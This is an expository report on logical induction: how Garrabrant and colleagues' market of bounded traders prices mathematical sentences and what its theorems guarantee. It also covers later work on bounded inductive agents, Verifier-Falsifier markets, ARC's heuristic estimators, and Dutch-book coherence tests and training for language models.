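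The definition uses *plausible worlds* to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. Some plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, a plausible world can make the same digit of π both a 7 and an 8, because the form of those two sentences doesn't show that they conflict. That world stays plausible until the deductive process outputs something that excludes it. The standard is deliberately low so that a program can check it for any finite list of sentences.

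Now let Tᵢ be the trade that a trader makes on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T) be the value of T in world W. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set of values

> W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is a fixed limit to what the trader could ever turn out to have lost, and no limit to what it could turn out to have gained. The logical induction criterion is then a single sentence:

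> A sequence of prices is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it relative to that process.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the deductive process outputs the sentence. From then on the trader gains 50 cents every day and risks nothing, so these prices fail the criterion.

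A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, although it never becomes clear which ten are valuable. Under the definition, this counts as a gain of at least $5.

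### A trader in mispriced digits

Suppose that on each day n the price of "the nth decimal of π is a 7" is 5 cents, and that the deductive process reveals the digit before the next day. A trader buys one share every day. None of the first 12 decimals is a 7, so the trader is down 60 cents after 12 days. The 13th is a 7, which puts it 35 cents ahead. The first 100 decimals include eight 7s, so by then it has spent $5 and received $8. The first 1,000 include 95, so by then it has spent $50 and received $95. If 7s keep appearing about a tenth of the time, the trader's gains have no upper limit but its losses are limited, so it exploits the price of 5 cents.

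This trader needs two refinements before it satisfies the definition. First, its purchases must vary continuously with the price. At the moment it switches abruptly from buying to not buying when the price stops being "too low". It could instead buy a whole share at 8 cents or less, nothing at 9 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between, such as half a share at 8.5 cents. Second, it must limit how much it buys while answers are pending. If it bought a share every day while waiting years for the first result, its possible losses would grow without limit. The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof therefore tracks which sentences are still open and never holds more than one share's worth of them.

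The early decimals of π are quick to calculate, so a logical inductor's prices for sentences about them would soon be close to 0 or 1. A lasting price of 10 cents makes sense only for digits too far along to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues chose positions using the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. With its usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe. There is no hope of checking a sentence such as "the digit in that position is a 7", even though it is easy to write down.

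### The algorithm

The main theorem is that for every deductive process there is a program whose prices satisfy the criterion. The program simulates the traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders as a group gain almost nothing.

The algorithm begins by listing all the efficient traders. No program can determine in general whether another program is efficient, so the list contains every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that entry makes no trade. The list therefore contains every efficient trader and nothing else.

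The algorithm next caps each trader's losses. For every whole number b, it makes a version of the trader whose trades are shrunk as needed so that it is never more than b dollars down in any plausible world. Suppose the cap is $5, the trader is already $3 down in some plausible world, and today's trade could lose it another $4 there. The algorithm halves the trade, so that it can lose only the remaining $2. If the original trader has already reached the cap, the capped version stops trading. A trader whose losses would never have reached the cap trades exactly as before.

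The algorithm then adds all of these versions together into one large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues called the trading firm:

> firm's trade on day n = the sum, over all k and b, of 2^(−k−b) × (trade of the kth trader with cap b).

The kth trader joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active at once. The sum over caps b still has infinitely many terms, but on any given day all caps above a certain size have no effect, so the algorithm can add those terms together in one step. Because the weights shrink quickly, the firm as a whole can never be down more than $2.

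What remains is to find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Take a day on which it trades in only one sentence, and let T(x) be the number of shares it buys if the price is x. Now adjust the price from x to x + T(x), stopping at 0 or 1 if the result would go past them. Adding a number of shares to a price looks odd, but it moves the price up when the firm wants to buy and down when it wants to sell. T is continuous, so this adjustment is a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself, and it has a fixed point. At the fixed point one of three things is true:

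- the firm doesn't trade;
- the price is $1 and the firm is still buying, at a price that no share can exceed in value;
- the price is zero and the firm is still selling, for nothing.

It cannot make a profit in any of these cases. If T(x) is 0.1 − x, for example, the fixed point is a price of 10 cents. The same argument works for many sentences, but it needs Brouwer's theorem in as many dimensions as there are sentences.

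The fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm looks for rational prices close to it. It tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Each list can be checked because there are only finitely many combinations of true and false, and the search must succeed because all rational prices near enough to the fixed point meet this condition.

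In any world, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, over all days. It follows that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. Suppose one did. Its losses would have a limit, so one of the caps, b, would never affect it. The firm would include that capped version with a fixed positive weight, 2^(−k−b), so the gains from it would still be unlimited. The rest of the firm can lose at most $2, so the firm's total gains would also be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit.

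The fixed point depends on the continuity requirement. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that the market mechanism resembles one that Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used in 2012 to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. Their addition was to let the events be all the sentences of a formal language. They also noted that in the usual ways of combining expert advice, including Solomonoff's, the experts predict the world, whereas a trader doesn't have to. If the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy one share of each and gain 10 cents,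 whatever φ means.

### Where the prices end up

Nearly every theorem about logical inductors is proved by showing that if the prices lacked the stated property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

The simplest theorem is that every price converges. For every sentence φ,

> Pₙ(φ) tends to a limit, P∞(φ), as n grows.

If a price kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader doesn't have to predict the swings, because it sees the current price before it trades. It only has to avoid raising its stakes from one swing to the next, because its possible losses would then have no limit.

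The limit prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. P∞ is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. If the axioms prove that φ and ψ can't both be true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). The prices therefore approach those of a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but need never reach them.

The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, accumulating any number of shares without spending more than $1. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, it remains true in some plausible world, where the trader's wealth would grow without limit, and the definition of a logical inductor rules this out. Garrabrant and colleagues called this property non-dogmatism.

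P∞ also gives a positive probability to all of the infinitely many axioms of set theory being true together, assuming they are consistent. If each axiom had an independent 50% chance of being true, that probability would be zero. The same result holds for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. If the language has extra symbols that stand for a stream of observations, P∞ also predicts that stream at least as well as Solomonoff's ideal predictor, up to a constant factor. Conditioning the prices on a new axiom ψ, by dividing Pₙ(φ and ψ) by Pₙ(ψ), gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

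### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Convergence alone is easy to achieve. A program could price every sentence at $0 and raise the price to $1 when it finds a proof. The more interesting theorems are about prices that are accurate long before a proof is found.

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems that some efficient program can write down, however hard they may be to prove. Then

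> Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.

A program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though the axioms can't prove this as a general rule, and take longer and longer to run as n grows. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. That proof may not appear until vastly later than day n, but from some day onwards the sentence's price on day n is already close to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

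The prices also come to reflect how sentences are related. For a distant digit of π, exactly one of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9" is true. On day n, the ten prices for the nth such digit add up to nearly $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting until the digit is known. A general theorem covers every linear relationship of this kind that an efficient program can list.

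None of this settles how the $1 should be divided among the ten digits. For that, Garrabrant and colleagues needed to define what it means for a sequence of sentences to look random. Give each sentence φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights must have an infinite sum, and an efficient program must be able to write down continuous formulas that yield them from the prices so far. Weights of 0 and 1 simply pick out some of the sentences. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such choice of weights,

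> (w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) tends to p,

where tᵢ is 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it. In other words, no efficient method can pick out a part of the sequence in which the sentences are true more or less often than usual. The theorem is that for such a sequence

> Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

The proof uses the trader that buys mispriced digits. The amounts it buys form a permitted set of weights, so in the long run a proportion p of its shares must pay out. If it paid appreciably less than p per share, it would exploit the prices. The earlier result about theorems is the special case where p is 1.

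So if 7s occur a tenth of the time among the distant digits of π, and no efficient method can pick out where they are more common, the price on day n of "the nth distant digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The theorem assumes that the digits are unpredictable in this way and doesn't prove it.

Ideally, the prices would also be well calibrated, so that about 80% of the sentences priced at 80 cents are true. Garrabrant and colleagues found that a good reasoner can appear badly calibrated. In their example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block is true if a certain distant digit is even and false if it is odd. The right probability is 50% throughout. But if the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the block of 10,000 then turns out false, at most 10% are.

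The calibration theorem therefore has a condition. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents settles, it settles near 80%. If it never settles, it still keeps returning to near 80%. Another theorem removes the condition for predictions spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can work out how each one turned out before the next is due. A broader definition of pseudorandomness also covers the blocks, so the prices there do approach 50 cents.

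### Beliefs about its own prices

A program computes the prices, and PA can express statements about programs, so some PA sentences are about the prices themselves, such as "the price of φ on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". For any sequence of such sentences that an efficient program can generate, the prices of the true ones approach $1 and the prices of the false ones approach zero, except when the price described is almost exactly at an endpoint of the stated range.

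The exception matters for paradoxes. Using Gödel's method, one can construct for each day n a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) is below 80 cents. If its price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If its price were clearly higher, they would sell. The theorem is that

> Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.8.

Garrabrant and colleagues used the analogy of a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become confident that it is false, it becomes true, so your probability is pushed towards 80%. It ends up so close that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%, though you think there is an 80% chance that it will.

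The theorems about future prices are relevant to the agenda's problem of successors. Let m be a day after n, which may depend on n in any way that is not too hard to compute. The simplest theorem is that, as n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the inductor's day-n expectation of its price on day m. So the prices never settle into a pattern like "this is worth 30 cents now, but tomorrow it will probably be worth 60".

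That is weaker than trust. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, gave the example of a reasoner who thinks φ 50% likely and is sure that it will later work out the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected future probability is also 50%, so it satisfies the theorem, yet it has no confidence at all in its later self. Real trust would be closer to this:

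> the probability of φ now, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least p.

As it stands this is false, and nobody should want it to be true. Suppose φ is the sentence "my later probability will be below p". Given that the later probability will be above p, φ is certainly false. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues proved replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one. Let v be 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is above p by more than some small margin, and in proportion in between. Let t be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

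> the expected value of t × v on day n is at least p times the expected value of v,

apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. Roughly, an inductor that learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of something would become about 95% sure of it at once. It can still expect to do better than its later self on paradoxical sentences, where the later price is within a hair of the boundary.

This is an advance on formal proof, where Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on PA from endorsing its own reasoning in general. Probabilities and a little blurring make a general endorsement possible. But the theorem is about later prices of the same program, while the agenda's question was about a new and more capable system, which is a harder case.

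Similarly, if PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1. The price of the unrestricted statement "PA is consistent" approaches a limit strictly between $0 and $1, because PA can neither prove nor refute it.

### Whether it is the right criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that writers since 1950 or earlier had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to have only two: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against them in practice. Ten more turned out to follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something, and better evidence than if the definition had built in each property separately. Most of the list also predates the theory, so Garrabrant and colleagues couldn't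 easily have tailored it to suit their result.

One of the five remaining properties is Haim Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general rule should become certain of the rule. No computable method can meet this requirement and also approach coherent beliefs. For example, if a program never halts but PA can't prove it, a logical inductor comes to expect that the program won't halt within any given computable time, but never becomes certain that it runs forever.

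The algorithm plainly fails in two other ways. It is inefficient, and it can't be directed to concentrate on a question that matters, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

It is unclear how well logical inductors do on the last two, which are giving old evidence proper weight when someone thinks of a new theory and answering questions about impossible situations. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have said that some elliptic curves are not modular. Now that the theorem has been proved, logic alone allows any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. A logical inductor's prices might give the sensible answer in the days before a proof arrives, but no theorem guarantees this, and in the limit the probability to condition on is zero. The agenda's question of what would happen if an agent acted differently is of this kind.

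### Objections to the guarantees

The guarantees hold only in the limit. One of the theorems shows that changing a logical inductor's prices in any way on any finite number of days yields another logical inductor. The prices could all be zero for the first trillion days, so the criterion implies nothing about the price of any particular sentence on any particular day.

There is also no general way to calculate how quickly the prices of theorems approach $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem φ and every margin of error, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1. One could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price is ever outside a margin after the calculated day. A sentence with no proof has a limit price below $1, so it will fail this check for a small enough margin. No program can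 decide provability for a theory like PA, so no program can calculate such a day for every theorem and margin.

This argument rules out a computable rate of convergence that covers all theorems. Useful rates may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence was worth studying. Until someone finds such rates, a user can't tell from the algorithm's price for a digit of π whether the algorithm has started to learn about digits.

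The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. Each day it goes through possible price lists one at a time, and for each list it checks the combinations of true and false for the sentences the firm trades in. With 300 sentences there can be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the atoms in the visible universe. The algorithm also uses far more computation than the traders it defends against, which makes its success against them less surprising.

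Garrabrant and colleagues agreed that the algorithm is not for practical use, and compared it to Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run. They argued that Solomonoff's approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is nonetheless common in statistics and machine learning. Their framework doesn't require polynomial-time traders, so one could choose a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, and use standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They left it as an open empirical question whether the result would be any good. The comparison shows that an unusable ideal can resemble useful methods, but it isn't evidence that this one will lead to any.

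Another objection is that the criterion is too permissive. It tests prices against one deductive process at a time, so a program that already contains that process's future output could satisfy it without learning anything. The objection doesn't apply to the algorithm itself, which works for every deductive process, and a stricter definition could require this.

The criterion also excludes a market that quotes the limit prices P∞ from the first day and never changes them. These prices are perfectly coherent, but a trader can exploit them. Roughly speaking, the trader stakes $1 on a question that no proof will ever settle, backs whichever answer the prices make less likely, and puts all its winnings on the next such question. It can't lose more than its $1. The deductive process never rules out the world where the trader is always right, and in that world its money at least doubles each time.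 A logical inductor would respond by raising its prices for that world, which a market with fixed prices can't do.

It seems strange to call the final state of a good learner irrational. This happens because the definition of exploitation counts wealth that a trader has only in some plausible world and will never collect. Unpublished work on a looser criterion that permits fixed prices of this kind suggests that the change would make little difference, because any single method that met the looser criterion for every deductive process would also meet the original.

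### Publication and checking

The full proofs are in the 2016 preprint, which runs to more than 120 pages. A much shorter peer-reviewed version appeared at the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues left all the proofs out of that version for lack of space and referred readers to the preprint, so the conference paper's acceptance is weak evidence that any referee worked through the proofs.

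The preprint proves each of five central theorems twice: convergence, coherence in the limit, non-dogmatism, the result on sequences of theorems, and the result on pseudorandom sequences. This gives some protection against mistakes, though the same five people wrote both sets of proofs. The proofs were written by hand, and neither paper mentions checking them by computer, as Duclaux and colleagues later did for proofs about bounded cooperation.

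The construction of the algorithm takes about nine pages and uses nothing more advanced than Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so a mathematician can check in an afternoon that logical inductors exist. The theorems on self-trust rest on a much longer chain of lemmas in the appendix, so a proof in Lean would be most useful for them.

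## What logical induction was used for

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by pricing bets on them. The obvious way for an agent to use these prices is to take the action with the highest expected reward, but this runs into the agenda's problem of defining what would happen if the agent acted differently. When the prices imply that an action is bad, the agent never takes it, so bets on its outcome never pay out and traders can't profit by correcting a mistake.

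### A criterion for decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, responded by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks one of finitely many options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

The criterion compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent picks an option too, and estimates its reward. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

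- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it and found it wanting. In other words, there are test rounds in which the agent followed the hypothesis's recommendation, and the sum of (reward − promise) over those rounds falls without limit.

Suppose that each round offers a choice between a certain payment of 0.4 and a bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average when the agent tests the hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore gains about 0.01 per test, and its record never falls without limit. This means the agent can reject it only finitely often, so from some round onwards the agent's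 own estimate must be at least 0.49. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, it must earn that much, which it can do only by choosing the bet nearly every time. If the certain payment were 0.6 instead, and a hypothesis recommended it and promised 0.6, the payment would always match the promise and the agent would learn to choose it.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved general versions of both halves of this example. If some option efficiently guarantees a given reward, the agent's average reward is at least that much in the limit. If an option is a lottery whose results look random to any method as powerful as the agent, the agent earns at least the lottery's average.

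An auction among hypotheses produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, then deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. The combined allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's own allowance adds up to infinity over time, so a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, whereas the logical induction algorithm has to search through lists of prices.

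The theory also covers games between two such agents. In a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas where each agent cares only about the current round's reward, the two can settle into almost constant cooperation if they happen to test defection in the same rounds. Each then finds that defecting gives a reward of 0 (on the payoffs used in this report, before rescaling), and any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward from defection keeps failing its tests. But the theorem shows only that this can happen. It also allows outcomes arbitrarily close to constant defection, because it requires only that each player gets more than the other could limit them to.

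Oesterheld and colleagues described their theory as partly inspired by logical induction. They kept the idea that a rational agent should withstand every rival in an efficiently computable class, but replaced traders who bet on statements with hypotheses that recommend actions. Their theory therefore extends the method more than any one theorem. It lacks the coherence of a logical inductor's probabilities, and they left open whether a modified criterion could provide it. They also asked whether the theory could help build better real-world systems.

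### Bets that no observation can settle

The twin prime conjecture states that for every number n, there are two primes above n that differ by 2. No finite search can verify or refute it. A logical inductor built on Peano Arithmetic (PA) still assigns it a market price, but if PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture, that price settles between 0 and 1. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) looked for a market whose prices would track truth instead of provability.

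A bet on a statement could pay out according to whether the statement is true when only numbers up to t are considered, with t increasing over time. This rule fails for "some number is at least as large as every number", which is true for every t, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member, but false when all numbers are considered. There is a proof that no computable payment rule of this kind works for all sufficiently complicated statements.

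They instead defined a share in a statement as the right to play the Verifier in a game against a Falsifier. For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier names a number and the Verifier must answer with a pair of twin primes above it. (In the full version, the players name finite sets of numbers.) The game ends in a claim that anyone can check by calculation, and the winner gets $1. The price of a share is what traders will pay to play as the Verifier.

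As in logical induction, no efficient trader can exploit the market, and every price converges. The price tends to $1 if the Verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and to $0 if the Falsifier has one. If the twin prime conjecture is true, the Verifier can win by searching upwards from the Falsifier's number until it finds a pair of twin primes. If the conjecture is false, the Falsifier can win by naming a number above the last pair. So this market would eventually price the conjecture correctly, even if Peano arithmetic (PA) can't decide it.

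It does worse on some statements that are trivially true. "Every program either stops or runs forever" becomes a game in which the Falsifier names a program and the Verifier names a time by which the program will stop if it ever does. The Falsifier wins by naming a later time at which the program stops. The Verifier has no computable winning strategy, because one would solve the halting problem. The Falsifier has none either, because the Verifier could answer any program with a late enough time. The theorem therefore gives no limit for the price, while a logical inductor's price tends to $1 because PA proves the statement.

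Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh called logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and presented their market as an alternative to it. They objected that logical induction makes no special use of the relationship between "some number has this property" and claims about particular numbers, and that it assumes a formal theory without explaining why anyone should believe it. Their proof that the market can't be exploited still follows the same plan as the one for logical induction, combining the traders into one large trader that can't profit.

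### The Alignment Research Center's estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on a problem that sounds much like logical uncertainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. The estimator should treat two things as independent unless an argument shows that they are related.

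In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argued that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, so its present estimate should equal the estimate it expects to give after seeing more arguments. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit. The paper gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimals of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is taken to average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true total of 78.

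"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" discusses logical inductors as related work and acknowledges that they resemble heuristic estimators. The difference is that a logical inductor learns from how earlier bets turned out, like someone who has seen many twin primes and expects more. A heuristic estimator deduces its guess from the structure of the problem, for example by multiplying the chances that x and x + 2 are prime.

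ARC has since applied the idea to neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses the structure of a wide network with random weights to calculate its average output, without running it on sample inputs. Its account of the idea's origins credits the 2022 paper and a 2025 paper by Neyman and colleagues, and doesn't mention logical induction. According to a researcher's description of its current agenda, ARC hopes to monitor a model's training and use the structure found there to improve estimates of how the model will behave.

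This evidence shows only that ARC's work resembles logical induction. Paul Christiano co-wrote MIRI's papers on cooperation by proof and on reflective oracles, so there was probably some influence, but ARC's papers present the work as a separate approach.

### Dutch books against language models

Researchers have also started betting against the probabilities that language models state. That alone doesn't show that logical induction influenced them, because Bruno de Finetti had already used guaranteed betting losses to define coherent probabilities in the 1930s. Logical induction added a limit on the traders' computing time and included traders who profit in the long run without being sure of winning any one bet.

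Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to evaluate forecasts of distant events without waiting for the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, they wrote ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%, and measured the profit a trader could guarantee by trading with an automated market that used the model's probabilities as its starting prices. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation guarantee a profit of about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing a check.

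They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and gave most of them 500 sets of related questions per check. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check more than half the time. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, though the correlation varied by check. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B), the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

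They then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers until no one could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

The bibliography lists an encyclopedia article on Dutch-book arguments but not logical induction. There is a personal link, because Pallavi Sudhir had written the paper on unverifiable bets earlier the same year. The idea may well have come through Sudhir, but because the work doesn't credit logical induction, it counts here as a similar idea rather than a use of it.

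Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the same kind of incoherence more exhaustively. They showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. Four ranges give 14 such events. A standard optimisation method then finds

> the largest profit, in the worst outcome, from bets with a total stake of at most 1.

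In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges for a stock, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined, although the separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%. A trader who buys a third of a share in each range and sells a third of a share in the combination gains 0.0111, whatever the stock does. The same amount is the smallest shift to each of the three probabilities that would make them add up.

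The study covered 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and day, with 365,100 queries in all. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more coherent than newer and stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

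GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, and the worst of them raised the profit about tenfold. Even a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning had a measurable effect. The profit almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions together, so it could evidently give coherent answers when it could see how the questions were related.

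Andrews and Sarkar built their measure on de Finetti's theorem and called Paleka and colleagues' work the closest to their own. They didn't cite logical induction.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, worked on the problem that had made the earlier repair fail. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, at least one number is wrong, but you can't tell which from the numbers alone. Setting both to 45% makes them consistent but may make the better forecast less accurate. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers.

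For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, and a GPT-5.1 system with web search made forecasts for all of them. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then revised the forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, the revisions reduced the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut the measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. Mechanically adjusting the probabilities until they were consistent improved accuracy by only 2.8%, and the trained method without the reasoning improved it by 2.7%.

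This is the most practical of the three results. Yuan and colleagues cite neither logical induction nor de Finetti among their 41 references, but they do cite Paleka and colleagues, so the documented influence came through research on testing language models.

### Training a model against bounded traders

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) is the one clear case of a paper borrowing from logical induction, which it credits for the idea of limiting the traders. The paper proposes a measurable definition of what it means for a language model to understand a set of words. A model understands them to degree (k, ε) if no trader can guarantee a profit above ε, per unit of total stake, using bets on at most k logically related statements. Bets on two statements cover negation and paraphrase, and bets on three cover rules such as "if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then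 A is higher than C". Checking all combinations is computationally intractable, so a real system can be coherent only up to some level.

The definition also treats the same question asked in two formats as a pair. Suppose half the authors in a model's training data believe that one mountain is higher than another, and half believe the opposite. Believers write in a formal style 70% of the time and disbelievers 30% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70% in a formal context and 30% in an informal one. A trader can sell a share at 70 cents in the first context and buy one at 30 cents in the second. The shares cancel out, so the trader keeps 40 cents whichever mountain is higher. With the total stake capped at 1, as the definition requires, the trader can only trade half a share each way, and the profit is 20 cents. (The paper's theorem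 gives the larger figure, which doesn't fit its own definition.)

More data would not remove this inconsistency, because the training objective rewards these answers. One could object that the model has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepted this but replied that users freely choose how to format a question, and their choice has no bearing on the mountains. The argument therefore shows that predicting text and giving stable answers are different goals, not that the model reasons badly about text.

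The proposed remedy makes the trader part of the training. The model outputs its probabilities, the trader places the most profitable bets it can, and training penalises the model for that profit as well as for errors on the ordinary task. A third penalty, the anchor, applies to wrong probabilities on statements already known to be true or false. Dragonevskiy ran five experiments, recording the criteria for success in the project's own files before each one.

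The first experiment measured four existing models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and nearly ended the project. The rule was to stop if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model, and no median exceeded 0.024. Dragonevskiy accepted the result for that measure, then found a problem in the data that the average had hidden. The mean profit between a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format was 0.15 against the smallest model, 0.02 against a 3-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family, and 0.06 against the 7-billion one. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers. Because this explanation came after the results, the training experiments used new criteria.

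The second experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model against the best possible trader for pairs of statements, without the anchor. The profit from negation almost vanished, but two of the four runs became coherent at the expense of accuracy. A model can leave a trader no profit by assigning 50% to every statement or by being consistently certain of falsehoods. Dragonevskiy added the anchor in the third experiment, which met all the criteria. Eight of its ten runs were stable.

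The fifth experiment included the most informative comparison, with the anchor but no trader. The table combines it with the third.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Profit from negation (median) | Profit between formats (mean) | Accuracy on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Task only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Task and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 | – |
| Task, anchor and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

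The trader accounts for all of the improvement between formats. For negation, the anchor alone cut the profit by more than half, and the trader accounts for the rest of the reduction. The anchor had this effect because it trained the model to give the right probability for many statements and their negations.

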